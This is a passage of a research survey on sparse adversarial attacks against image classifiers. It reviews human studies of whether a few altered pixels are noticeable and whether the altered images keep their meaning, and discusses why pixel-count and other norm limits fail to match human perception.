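Two other papers make the same observation to justify a cap. *AutoAdversary* (2022) notes that changes of up to 128 levels can fool a classifier with only a few pixels but are easy to see. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) attributes the visibility to pixels that differ sharply from their surroundings in brightness or colour. These two papers and Croce and Hein's propose less visible attacks, so they have a reason to stress how visible the alternative is. Carlini and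 Wagner, and Cinà and colleagues, had no such reason and still found their own attacks visible. However, all of these researchers already knew about the alterations in the pictures they judged, which makes a speck easier to find than for someone seeing the image for the first time.

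## Do people notice scattered pixel changes?

Researchers who have inspected their own altered images disagree about whether a few changed pixels are noticeable. Carlini and Wagner found theirs noticeable, as did Croce and Hein. *SparseFool* presents examples at three levels of sparsity and describes the noise at the two sparsest levels as either imperceptible or sparse enough to be negligible, but says the noise may become quite perceptible when more pixels change.

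Experiments with other people are a better guide, but few have tested scattered pixel changes. The most informative one, by Sen and colleagues, used artificial patterns of changed pixels, none of which came from a sparse attack.

### Turning up a change until it shows

Sen and colleagues measured just noticeable differences on three photographs that often appear in papers on adversarial attacks: a panda, a macaw and a cat, each resized to 299 by 299 pixels. Participants viewed a photograph and pressed the right arrow key to strengthen a change to it or the left arrow key to undo a step. Each press of the right key moved every affected channel value by one more level out of 255. Participants submitted the picture as soon as it looked different from the original, which they had to remember but could go back to at any time.

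Values below 128 went up and the others went down, so every value could move by 128 levels without leaving the valid range. Participants who still saw nothing at a change of 128 levels could give up.

The changes followed ten fixed patterns, which Sen and colleagues call directions. Eight of them were artificial:

| Pattern | Pixels changed | Channel values changed | Median change when noticed (levels) |
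|---|---|---|---|
| Red channel of the centre pixel | 1 | 1 | About half the trials given up |
| Red channel of one random pixel | 1 | 1 | About half the trials given up |
| Red channel of random pixels | 288 | 288 | 57.5 (panda), 62 (cat) |
| All channels of random pixels | 96 | 288 | 31 (panda) |
| Red channel of pixels around the eyes | 288 | 288 | 37 (cat) |
| All channels in a central 8 by 12 rectangle | 96 | 288 | 35 (cat) |
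| All channels in a central 101 by 101 square | 10,201 | 30,603 | 6 (panda), 12 (cat) |
| All channels of every pixel | 89,401 | 268,203 | 9.5 (panda) |

The other two patterns came from FGSM and PGD, standard attacks that spread small changes over the whole image. The arrow keys scaled the attack's change up or down.

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people with consistently good records on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each completed 34 trials, which took 33 minutes on average. Four were guard trials, in which the picture stayed the same for 19 presses and became very noisy at the twentieth. To remove people who weren't paying attention, the researchers excluded anyone who submitted even one guard picture before step 18 or after step 22, which left 42 participants.

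A single changed red value was hard to see. Sen and colleagues report that participants gave up on 50.8% of trials when the centre pixel was changed and 51.6% when a random pixel was. This is the study's best evidence that a sparse change can be invisible, but it is weak evidence about the one-pixel attack, which changes all three channels by more than 120 levels each on average. Red contributes only about 30% of a pixel's brightness in the usual conversion to grey, so changing it by 128 levels shifts the brightness by only about 38.

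The 96 random pixels are closer to a real sparse attack. They make up 0.1% of the photograph, the median share that CornerSearch altered on Restricted ImageNet. Half the participants had noticed them in the panda by the time each channel had changed by 31 levels. An attack that uses only extreme colours usually changes a pixel much more than that, so a careful viewer who had the original would probably notice the altered pixels.

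However, the task made the changes easier to find than they would be in ordinary inspection. Participants knew the picture was changing, and they could make the changed pixels flicker by stepping quickly back and forth between versions. The pixels were changed at random positions, which differ from those an attack would target. Sen and colleagues also point out that three photographs are a small sample.

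Changing the values in the 8 by 12 rectangle on the cat by 20 levels or more happened to make the network Inception V3 label the cat a lynx. The median participant noticed the rectangle only at 35 levels, so between 20 and 35 levels, a change to 0.1% of the pixels caused a wrong label without most participants noticing. The pixels were adjacent, not scattered, and each changed much less than it would in an unbounded sparse attack. Sen and colleagues use this example to show that the usual cap of 8 levels per value can make defenders overlook a real threat.

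### Why no pixel norm fits

If a norm matched human perception, all just noticeable changes to a photograph would be the same size under that norm. Sen and colleagues tested whether they are.

L0 size does not determine whether people notice a perturbation. The pattern of 96 random pixels has an L0 size of 288 channel values at every strength above zero, but the change is invisible at 1 level, and half the participants have noticed it at 31 levels.

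The other norms do depend on strength, so they need a different test. When a pattern moves $s$ values by $a$ levels each, its size under any norm with $p$ above zero is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(s \cdot a^p\right)^{1/p} = a\,s^{1/p}$$

For any $p$, two patterns with the same $s$ therefore have the same size only if they also have the same $a$. If any of these norms measured visibility correctly, people would notice both patterns at the same strength.

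Visibility depended on more than the number of values changed. In the cat image, participants noticed changes to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37 levels, but changes to 288 red values at random positions only at 62. In the panda image, they noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at 57.5 levels, but changes to all three channels of 96 pixels, also 288 values, at 31. If the thresholds were equal, differences this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments for the cat and once in 5,000 for the panda. Sen and colleagues had expected the first result, because people look at eyes. The second is consistent with the eye being more sensitive to brightness than to colour, though the two patterns also differ in how many pixels they change.

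The formula also predicts that a pattern that changes more values should become noticeable at a smaller change per value. This mostly held, but not for the two largest patterns on the panda picture. Participants noticed the 101 by 101 square at 6 levels, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

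To put a number on the mismatch, the 2020 version of the study introduces a condition number. For a distance measure $d$ and an original image $x_0$, let $x_v$ be the just noticeable picture in direction $v$. Then

$$\kappa(d) = \frac{\max_v d(x_v, x_0)}{\min_v d(x_v, x_0)}$$

A perfect measure gives every just noticeable picture the same distance, so its condition number is 1. A value of 14 means that the largest just noticeable change is 14 times the size of the smallest. Any single limit on the size would then be far too strict in some directions or far too loose in others. For the four norms in the table, Sen and colleagues obtained these values from the median of the participants who noticed each change:

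| Photograph | L1 | L2 | L3 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 73,853 | 142.6 | 17.8 | 14 |
| Macaw | 499,559 | 95.7 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Cat | 46,460 | 89.7 | 11.2 | 14 |

L3 is the same formula with $p = 3$. These medians leave out the people who gave up. A second calculation includes them with infinite thresholds and uses the first quartile, the point by which a quarter of participants had noticed. It gives 5.7 to 20.3 for L3 and 17.1 to 24.2 for L-infinity. All of these figures are lower bounds on the true condition number because they come from only ten directions.

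The published tables omit L0, but its condition number must be at least 268,203, because the largest pattern changes 268,203 values and the smallest changes one. That figure depends heavily on including such extreme patterns. If the study had used only the four patterns with 288 values, L0 would have scored a perfect 1, even though the strength at which people noticed those patterns varied by a factor of about two. The simpler objection that L0 ignores how much each value changes is therefore more telling than the condition number.

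### Three kinds of inspector

Sen and colleagues always let participants look at the original image again. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) compared inspectors who had different amounts of information. They ran 20 published attacks on six image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ten of the attacks were evasion attacks, which alter an image to fool a trained classifier. The other ten were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the classifier beforehand so that it responds to a chosen trigger, such as a small black-and-white square in a corner.

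The participants were senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions. Each questionnaire showed 20 images or pairs of images, and the study collected 30,369 judgements from 1,526 questionnaires. Informed inspectors saw the original next to the altered image and said whether the two looked identical. Knowledgeable inspectors saw three untouched images from the same collection, then judged other images one at a time. Referenceless inspectors had no reference images for comparison.

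| Inspector | Altered images flagged | Untouched images flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 75.9% | 5.2% | 70.7 points |
| Knowledgeable | 62.2% | 12.5% | 49.7 points |
| Referenceless | 67.9% | 23.7% | 44.2 points |

The referenceless inspectors caught more altered images than the knowledgeable ones. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against the common claim that adversarial images easily go unnoticed by people who don't know the collection. But the referenceless inspectors also flagged nearly twice as many untouched images. They rank last once the false alarms are subtracted, so they were more suspicious rather than better at telling altered images from untouched ones.

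The false alarm rate depended heavily on the dataset. On MNIST-M, a collection of digits pasted onto patches of photographs, knowledgeable inspectors flagged 30.3% of the untouched images and referenceless inspectors flagged 48.8%. On ImageNet, each of the three groups flagged less than 5.5%. Tiny, blurred images can look tampered with even when they are untouched, so small images are a poor test of whether a change looks suspicious. Yet researchers most often test sparse attacks on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels.

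Inspectors spent little time on each image. The median informed inspector took 91 seconds for 20 pairs, or about four and a half seconds per pair, and the median knowledgeable inspector took 66 seconds for 20 images. Even so, most attacks were easy to spot. Informed inspectors detected 17 of the attacks more than 70% of the time.

The type of change also mattered. Inspectors could see changes to a picture's overall look when they had the original beside it, but could miss them without it. Informed inspectors, for example, noticed an Instagram colour filter 98.6% of the time, while the other two groups flagged it only 33% to 39% of the time. Inspectors detected small, strong patches about 90% of the time on average, whether or not they had the original. A conspicuous patch looks wrong by itself, and so do bright specks, although the study did not test them.

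### Why the pixel count pointed the wrong way

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the size of a change predicted how often people detected it. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If changing fewer pixels made an attack harder to see, the correlation between the number of changed pixels (L0) and detection would be positive. Across all the attacks it was −0.16 for informed inspectors, −0.35 for knowledgeable ones and −0.30 for referenceless ones, so attacks that changed fewer pixels were, if anything, slightly easier to detect.

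The correlation was negative because of the mix of attacks. The patches altered between 1.5% and 13.6% of the pixels, and the noise attacks altered between 65% and 99%. But relative to image size, the patches' largest single change was about 15 times that of the noise attacks. So the attacks that changed the fewest pixels also changed them most visibly.

Among the noise attacks alone, the correlation was 0.74 for informed inspectors and 0.60 for those without a reference. The pixel count tracks visibility in this group because attacks that alter more pixels also tend to change each one more. FGSM altered 99% of the pixels and moved each value by 7.6 levels on average. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack altered 65% and moved each value by 1.2 levels on average, and informed inspectors detected it only 23.3% of the time.

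In a laboratory study, *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) made 360 altered pictures from twelve ImageNet photographs, using six attacks at five strengths each. Eighteen people compared each altered picture with its original and rated the change from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The rank correlation between the ratings and L0, the number of changed pixels, had an absolute value of 0.915, close to the 0.958 for L2 and far above the 0.645 for L-infinity. But all six attacks spread their changes over the picture, and the number of changed pixels rose with the strength of the attack, so the high correlation for L0 does not show that pixel count measures visibility well.

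Neither study included an attack that scatters a few strongly altered pixels. Liu and colleagues used only the L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Their closest example was a backdoor trigger with a pattern scattered over the whole image, but it altered 26% of the pixels, and only moderately. A sparse attack with no limit on magnitude would resemble the patches in changing few pixels by large amounts, and the noise in having no distinct shape, so we can't assume that either group's detection rate applies to it.

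Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attacks with a very small L0 size are more likely to escape notice, which fits poorly with their negative correlations and their detection rates for patches. They base this on their finding that small fixed patches were harder to see in ImageNet pictures than in smaller pictures. Part of that difference comes from how they displayed the images. They enlarged the small pictures to four times their original width and height but shrank the ImageNet pictures to 200 by 200 pixels. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels thus filled 16 by 16 screen pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture and slightly less than 4 by 4 in an ImageNet one.

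They add that they had not seen an attack that was both weak and confined to a small region, and they doubt that such a change would reliably fool a network. The rectangle on the cat is a partial exception, although it was moderately strong and lynx is a similar class to cat.

### What a sound study needs

The first difficulty is getting careful answers from participants. Liu and colleagues tried Mechanical Turk with 200 questionnaires, each of which included two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different ones as a check. Workers called about half of each kind different, as would be expected from random clicking, so the researchers used students instead. Sen and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk and excluded 26 of 68 workers to keep their results usable.

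*SCOOTER*, by Fazlija and colleagues, sets out a procedure for studying whether people notice changes to images. It was designed for attacks that recolour or regenerate pictures, but most of its steps apply equally to sparse ones. Participants must first read five colour-vision test images correctly and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. The main task includes six attention checks, of which three are badly distorted pictures and three contain written instructions to choose a certain answer. The procedure excludes anyone who fails two or more. In the first experiment, 128 people accepted the invitation and 74 remained. Of the others, 17 failed the colour test despite having declared normal colour vision, some probably because they answered carelessly.

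Participants then rate 50 untouched and 50 altered images, in random order, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). A participant is unlikely to see both versions of a picture. The ratings of untouched images show how suspicious participants are in general, and the procedure measures this baseline separately for each attack. For four of the six attacks, participants gave untouched images an average rating between 0.92 and 1.03. For the two diffusion-based attacks whose images were hardest to tell apart from untouched ones, the average for untouched images fell to 0.59 and 0.72, because people had become less sure of everything they saw. A detection rate from one study therefore can't be compared with a false-alarm rate from another.

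Researchers usually test whether two groups differ. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that an attack is imperceptible, because a small or inattentive sample will often miss a difference that exists. SCOOTER instead uses an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data rule out a gap in average ratings larger than 0.2 points. Simulations with the first three experiments suggested that 50 participants give stable averages. Even the best of the six attacks failed the test, with a gap of 1.1 points.

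Instructions can also influence the answers. *SCOOTER* briefly explains common ways of altering pictures, such as filters and colour changes in one area, so participants know to look for the kind of recolouring that some of the tested attacks use. Its practice pictures, though, come from a photo editor and not from any attack. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* went further and first showed participants one heavily perturbed image and one barely perturbed one. People who know what kind of noise to look for are likely to find more of it, so they are a fair model of a trained inspector but not of someone who glances at a picture.

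The size of the picture on the screen needs more attention for sparse changes than for noise, and a study that doesn't report it leaves out one of the main influences on its result. Like most online studies, SCOOTER doesn't control screen resolution, though it excludes phones and tablets. Fezza and colleagues controlled the apparent size of the picture by seating people at seven times its height from a calibrated monitor. At that distance, each of the 299 rows of pixels spans about 1.6 minutes of arc, so a lone pixel needs high contrast to be seen.

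### Direct tests of sparse attacks

Few studies have asked people to detect the output of a sparse attack. The clearest example is *GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which presents an attack that alters individual pixels and is designed to choose ones that people will overlook. It scores each candidate pixel by how much the change lowers the classifier's confidence, divided by an estimate of how visible the change is. The estimate rises with the size of the change and falls in textured areas, and it weights green most heavily and blue least.

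Sixty participants had five seconds to score each CIFAR-10 picture from 0 to 10 for how noticeable the change was. In most of the ten classes, the one-pixel attack was the most noticeable of the methods compared. This is direct evidence against the argument that altering as few pixels as possible keeps a change hidden, and it agrees with the earlier reasoning about magnitude. However, Liu, Zhao and colleagues had a stake in the comparison because they wanted to show that their own attack was less visible. CIFAR-10 pictures are also so small that each pixel takes up a relatively large share of the image, so the result doesn't show how noticeable the one-pixel attack would be in a large photograph.

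*Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) provides less direct evidence. It collected 39,680 ratings from 775 people who compared altered face pictures with the originals. People barely noticed a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, but gave lower quality ratings to images with changes concentrated in small areas. The paper concludes that concentrated local distortions tend to seriously reduce visual quality, and recommends that future attacks limit how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ.

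In the *IAP* experiment, by contrast, participants overlooked nearly all the patches that the attack had placed and adjusted to be hard to see. All 28 had a background in machine learning and 82% knew about adversarial examples, so inexperience doesn't explain the misses. A change confined to a small area can escape notice if the attack controls how that area looks. But a patch has many neighbouring pixels that can blend into one another, which an isolated speck lacks.

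Other recent tests of human detection used dense noise. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a way to alter photographs of faces so that image generators can't learn from them. In its test, 26 volunteers compared each altered picture with its original. They identified the altered one 88.3% of the time when pixel values could change by up to 16 levels. At 4 levels they were right 35% of the time, about the same as guessing among the three possible answers.

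In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal raised the limit on one attack's noise from 10 to 25. The attack's success rate rose from 76% to 100%, and the share of pictures that a majority of viewers correctly judged as altered or untouched rose from 47% to 68%. These studies show how dense noise becomes more visible as it gets stronger. No comparable curve exists for sparse attacks, with the pixel count and the magnitude varied separately. Sen and colleagues' 96 random pixels would give one point on such a curve, for one photograph of a panda.

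## Do people still recognise the image after a sparse change?

People can notice a sparse change and still name the picture correctly, so experiments on the *meaning-preserving* sense of imperceptible ask participants what an image shows rather than whether it has been altered. The main experiments on sparse changes used MNIST digits. In some, people recognised nearly every altered digit, but in others, changing about as many pixels made people read a different digit.

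### The saliency-map attack

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the saliency-map attack and tested the altered images on people. The attack brightens pixels in an image of a digit, two at a time, until the classifier gives it a chosen wrong label.

To choose a pair, the program calculates how quickly each label's score would change if a pixel became brighter. It then computes two sums for every pair, where $F_t$ is the score of the chosen label $t$ and $F_j$ the score of any other label:

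$$\alpha = \sum_{i \in \text{pair}} \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{i \in \text{pair}} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The program considers only pairs of pixels that, if brightened, would raise the chosen label's score ($\alpha > 0$) and lower the combined score of the other labels ($\beta < 0$). It picks the pair with the largest value of $-\alpha\beta$.

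Choosing pixels in pairs lets one pixel make up for a flaw in the other. For example, one pixel might have an effect of 5 on the chosen label and 0.1 on the others, while a second has effects of −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, because the first also helps the other labels and the second hurts the chosen one. Together they qualify, with strong combined effects of α = 4.5 on the chosen label and β = −5.9 on the others.

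The program turns both pixels fully white, removes them from the search and recalculates the effects. In the main experiment, it stopped if it had not succeeded after 56 rounds, when it had changed 112 of the 784 pixels.

Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on 30,000 digits, aiming for each of the nine wrong labels. It succeeded in 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts, and successful attempts changed an average of 32 pixels, or 4.02% of the image. A version that turns pixels black instead of white succeeded only 64.7% of the time, though its changes seemed harder to see. That fits what is known about masking, since white pixels are usually added to plain black background, while black pixels replace part of a stroke.

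### What people made of the altered digits

Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people on Mechanical Turk and asked them whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. One group of 74 saw unaltered digits and named 95.3% correctly. Another group of 184 saw digits with varying numbers of whitened pixels. They named 90% correctly when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the image (112 pixels), and 71% when it had changed more.

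A third group of 203 saw digits whose pixels had changed by varying amounts. When pixels moved by at most 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale, people named the digits about as well as the originals. When pixels moved by the full range, accuracy fell to about 90%. (The three groups add up to more than 349, so some people presumably took part more than once.)

Someone who sees a 5 covered in specks will still answer "5", so recognising a digit doesn't show that the specks are invisible. Papernot and colleagues concluded that people "cannot perceive" the changes because participants still classified the digits correctly, but they never asked participants whether they saw a change. The same paper reports that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the altered digits than in the untouched ones, which means the attack had made the images measurably rougher.

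In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues tested recognition and visible difference separately. They took the most heavily altered digits from Papernot and colleagues' collection and recruited 300 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person did three tasks: naming a digit, saying whether two images showed the same digit, and rating the similarity of two images from 0 to 10.

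Participants named 94.2% of the altered digits correctly, compared with 96.8% of the unaltered ones. (Harding and colleagues quote 95.3% as the earlier study's result for altered digits, but that figure is for unaltered ones.) When an altered digit appeared next to its original, participants correctly said that both showed the same digit in 97.9% of cases.

The similarity ratings, however, fell by about 0.02 points for each unit of L1 size, the total change in brightness. The L1 sizes ranged from 14 to 100, so the most altered digits should score nearly two points lower than the least altered. L1 size did not significantly predict how often people named the digit correctly. Harding and colleagues conclude that people noticed the changes but could still read the digits. Since participants had the original in front of them, this is evidence that the changes are visible side by side, but it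 leaves open whether the digits would look suspicious alone.

A second group of 300 people rated digits altered by FGSM, which changes every pixel slightly, and named only 82.7% of them correctly. But the average L1 size of these changes was more than five times as large as in the first experiment, so the comparison doesn't show that digits are inherently easier to recognise after sparse changes.

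### The same pixel count, a different digit

In these tests, the program picked pixels for their effect on a classifier. Sharif and colleagues asked what would happen if someone used the same number of pixels to mislead people as well. They altered 75 MNIST digits in two ways. One was the saliency-map attack, which succeeded on 68 of the 75. For the other, a team member edited each digit by hand in a photo editor, watching the classifier's answer and changing as few pixels as possible.

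They recruited 201 people through the online platform Prolific and assigned each to one version. Participants labelled 25 digits, each displayed at three sizes.

| Version of the digits | Participants | Average share of pixels changed | Answers matching the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73 | none | 95% |
| Saliency-map attack | 59 | 4.90% (about 38 pixels) | 97% |
| Edited by hand | 69 | 4.48% (about 35 pixels) | 3% |

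The hand edits changed slightly fewer pixels than the attack, yet people almost never gave the original label. People were confident in their answers, averaging 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for unaltered digits. The hand edits differed from the attack in where the changed pixels were. Pixels scattered around a digit leave its strokes intact, but the same number placed together can add or remove a stroke.

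Sharif and colleagues stress that this does not discredit the attacks already published, and that people may well read the images from those attacks correctly. It shows that an attack can change an image's meaning while staying within a limit on the number of changed pixels, not that attacks usually do so. If people read an edited 3 as an 8, a classifier that labels it "8" has arguably made no mistake.

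### When people change their answer and the classifier doesn't

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for "invariance-based" adversarial examples, the opposite of ordinary ones. These change people's answer but not the classifier's.

1. It takes a digit, such as an 8, and collects the training digits that have other labels, leaving out the least typical 20%.
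2. It rotates, shifts, shears and resizes these digits slightly, then picks the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. This might be a 3.
3. It marks the pixels where the two digits differ by more than half the brightness range.
4. It groups the marked pixels into clusters and applies every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates, including the unchanged 8.
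5. A neural network trained to generate digits scores how plausible each candidate looks, which lets the program choose one without a person checking them all.

The last two steps discard differences that don't affect which digit people read, which halves the pixel count on average. The program doesn't use the classifier it is meant to fool. It has no fixed limit on the pixel count, though it is designed to keep the count low. The median change was 25 pixels, or 3.2% of the image, compared with an average of 32 pixels for the saliency-map attack.

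Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. For 48 of the 100 digits altered in this way, at least 70% of those who saw the digit agreed on a new label. For 34, at least 70% kept the original label, and for the other 18, no label reached 70%. Everyone labelled 98 of 100 untouched digits correctly. The study's description implies that about ten people judged each altered digit, so the 70% threshold means about seven people.

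The attack therefore failed about half the time. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) also found that the algorithm doesn't assign the new labels correctly, and used labels from people instead. People have to check whether the small changes a program finds actually alter a digit's meaning.

The same five researchers continued this work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. They report that people relabelled 55 of the 100 digits, but they repeat the 2019 counts of 34 and 18 for the other digits, which would bring the total to 107. The 2019 counts of 48, 34 and 18 add up to 100, so 48 is the safer figure. The 55 may include digits for which a new label was only the most common answer, a looser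 standard that both papers use when testing classifiers.

In those tests, the classifiers did not always keep the old label. The table gives results for an undefended network and for the three defended networks that Tramèr and colleagues found most resistant to few-pixel changes. The middle column shows how often each network was still right when an ordinary attack could change 25 pixels. The last column covers the digits that people had relabelled.

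| Classifier | Right answers under a 25-pixel attack | Agreement with people on relabelled digits |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 80% |
| L0-Sparse, designed to resist few-pixel changes | 45% | 38% |
| Binary-ABS, which reduces pixels to black or white | 63% | 47% |
| Network trained on attacks of limited L2 size | 40% | 27% |

The undefended network usually agreed with people on the new label, while the defended ones usually didn't. A defence that makes a classifier ignore any change to 25 pixels also makes it ignore a 20-pixel change that turns a 3 into a 5. In a further experiment, training networks against larger L1 changes raised their accuracy under the 25-pixel attack from 41% to 65%, but they agreed less often with people on the relabelled digits. Resistance to few-pixel changes doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though, because a network trained against L-infinity attacks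 had 0% accuracy under the 25-pixel attack and still agreed with people only 56% of the time.

### Why a pixel limit guarantees neither

Changing 63 pixels can turn one genuine MNIST digit, a 3, into another, a 7. These two digits are the closest pair with different labels that Goodfellow lists by pixel count, after setting aside the 1s, many of which look like 7s. The saliency-map attack could change up to 112 pixels, nearly twice as many.

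Goodfellow compares the 3 and the 7 with a 4 to which he added random noise of up to 0.3 at every pixel. The noisy 4 is still plainly a 4, but all 784 pixels have changed, about twelve times as many as differ between the 3 and the 7.

He also argues that researchers limit perturbations so that they can apply an image's known label to nearby unlabelled images, not to make the perturbations imperceptible. In his view, the limit should therefore be as large as possible without changing the class. A 63-pixel limit is too high by this standard for one pair of real digits, and the 20-pixel change from 3 to 5 shows that a much lower limit can be too high as well.

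Could a better measure of distance solve the problem? Tramèr and colleagues call a distance $d$ aligned with people's judgement if every image with the same label as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any image with a different label. In symbols, where $\mathcal{O}$ is the label people give,

$$d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \mathcal{O}(x_1) = \mathcal{O}(x) \neq \mathcal{O}(x_2)$$

A distance that tracks meaning would always place an image closer to images with the same label than to images with a different one. Constructing such a distance is provably as hard as building a perfect classifier. Someone who had one could keep one example of each digit and correctly label any new image by finding the nearest example. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could define the distance as 0 between two images with the same label and 1 otherwise. A simple formula like the number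 of changed pixels is therefore very unlikely to track meaning in every case.

A low enough limit on the number of changed pixels might still protect the meaning of most digits. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits may make it impossible to mislead people, but warn that they may also rule out successful attacks. However, CornerSearch needed a median of only 7 pixels on MNIST, which leaves much less room to redraw a digit than 25 pixels do.

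Such a limit would not make the changes invisible, because each remaining speck can be just as bright.

### From digits to photographs

The digit results show that the number of changed pixels doesn't determine whether an image keeps its meaning. This also holds for photographs, but the specific numbers don't apply to them. A digit consists of a few thin strokes, so 20 well-placed pixels can add or remove one. People can recognise an animal in a photograph from its shape, texture and surroundings, even if part of it is missing. Jacobsen and colleagues designed their attack for datasets like MNIST, where comparing two images pixel by pixel is meaningful.

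Small objects are an exception. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch, and another in which a strawberry replaces a hermit crab. Random noise of the same L2 size as each replacement is imperceptible. They argue that such replacements must be possible in any collection with small objects, since a small change is enough to cover the object.

The argument applies even more directly to the pixel count, because covering an object changes only the pixels it occupies, while faint noise can change every pixel. An object that fills 1% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph covers about 500 pixels. CornerSearch changed a median of 50 pixels in photographs of this size, which is enough to cover a patch of about 7 by 7 pixels but far too few to replace most of the objects people photograph. Changing so few scattered pixels should therefore leave a photograph recognisable,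 even where the changes are easy to see.

Experiments with dense changes suggest some caution in assuming that people will still recognise small photographs. Sharif and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 pictures in which each value could change by up to 0.1, or about 25 levels. People gave the original label to 91% of the untouched pictures. This fell to 79% when the program kept the altered picture structurally similar to the original, and to 36% when it made the two structurally dissimilar.

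Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used a much tighter limit of 8 levels in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network and ran a small human test on the pictures that fooled it. They estimate that about 10% of the attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases under the same limit. In some of them, a lecture audience choosing from a short list of labels picked the one the attacker wanted.

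Whether people still recognise the image may depend on the kind of network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to fool robust networks misled people more easily than images made to fool ordinary ones. Sparse attacks also have to change more pixels to fool robust networks, so they might begin to alter what people see in very small photographs. These experiments can't show whether that happens, because the ones on photographs all used dense changes and the ones on sparse changes all used digits.

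## Does limiting how far each pixel may move make the change invisible?

A capped sparse attack limits how many pixels may change and how much each one's value may change. The cap limits the L-infinity size of the change and is the same for every pixel. A low enough cap hides the change, since nobody notices a pixel that changes by one level out of 255. But smaller changes also affect the classifier less, so the attacker has to alter more pixels to get the same effect.

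### The price of a cap

In the linear example, the margin was 3.0 and each mid-grey pixel had a weight of 5, so turning two of them white was enough to change the answer. If each pixel can change by at most 0.05, or about 13 levels, it adds only 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. The attacker then needs to change 13 pixels instead of 2, because 12 would only equal the margin.

If each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$ and all pixels have equal weight $w$, an attacker must change about $m/(w\epsilon)$ pixels to overcome a margin of $m$, so halving the cap doubles the count. In a real image, the weights vary and the attacker changes the highest-weight pixels first. Each additional pixel contributes less, so halving the cap should more than double the count.

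The results in *AutoAdversary* fit this reasoning. Its attack trains a small network to choose which channel values to change, and adjusts the changes separately, within the cap. It caused every image to be classified as a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Images | Cap (levels out of 255) | Channel values changed | Share of all values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 131 | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 320 | 10.4% |
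| ImageNet | 8 | 5,592 | 2.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 12,855 | 4.8% |

Halving the cap on how far each pixel may move multiplied the number of changed values by 2.4 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on ImageNet. At the tighter CIFAR-10 cap, the 320 changed values lie in 107 to 320 of the 1,024 pixels, so the attack may change nearly a third of the image.

In all four rows, the L2 size is about 95% of what it would be if every changed value had moved by the full cap, so the cap determines the typical change as well as the largest one.

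Limiting the largest change can make the others bigger. *AutoAdversary* compares the capped attack with Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, set to change about as many values in the ImageNet photographs. The L0 attack's largest change averaged about 17 levels, roughly twice the cap of 8, but its total perturbation had an L2 size of 1.26, compared with 2.22 for the capped attack. The L0 attack made a few larger changes and many small ones, while the capped attack moved almost every value it changed by 8 levels. The comparison used only pixel norms, so it leaves open which attack's changes people would notice first.

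### What the designers offer as evidence

An early capped attack was a variant of *SparseFool*. SparseFool treats the classifier as linear near the image and finds the channel value with the largest weight. It moves that value until the linear approximation changes its answer or the value reaches its limit, then goes on to the value with the next largest weight. Normally the limits are 0 and 255. To cap the change at $\delta$ levels, the program just uses tighter limits:

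$$\max(0,\, x_i - \delta) \;\le\; \hat{x}_i \;\le\; \min(255,\, x_i + \delta)$$

Here $x_i$ is the original value and $\hat{x}_i$ the altered one.

Without a cap on how far each pixel could move, SparseFool changed a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. In a test on 100 photographs with the network ResNet-101, raising the cap beyond about 25 levels barely affected the number of pixels changed. The attack fooled the network every time, whatever the cap.

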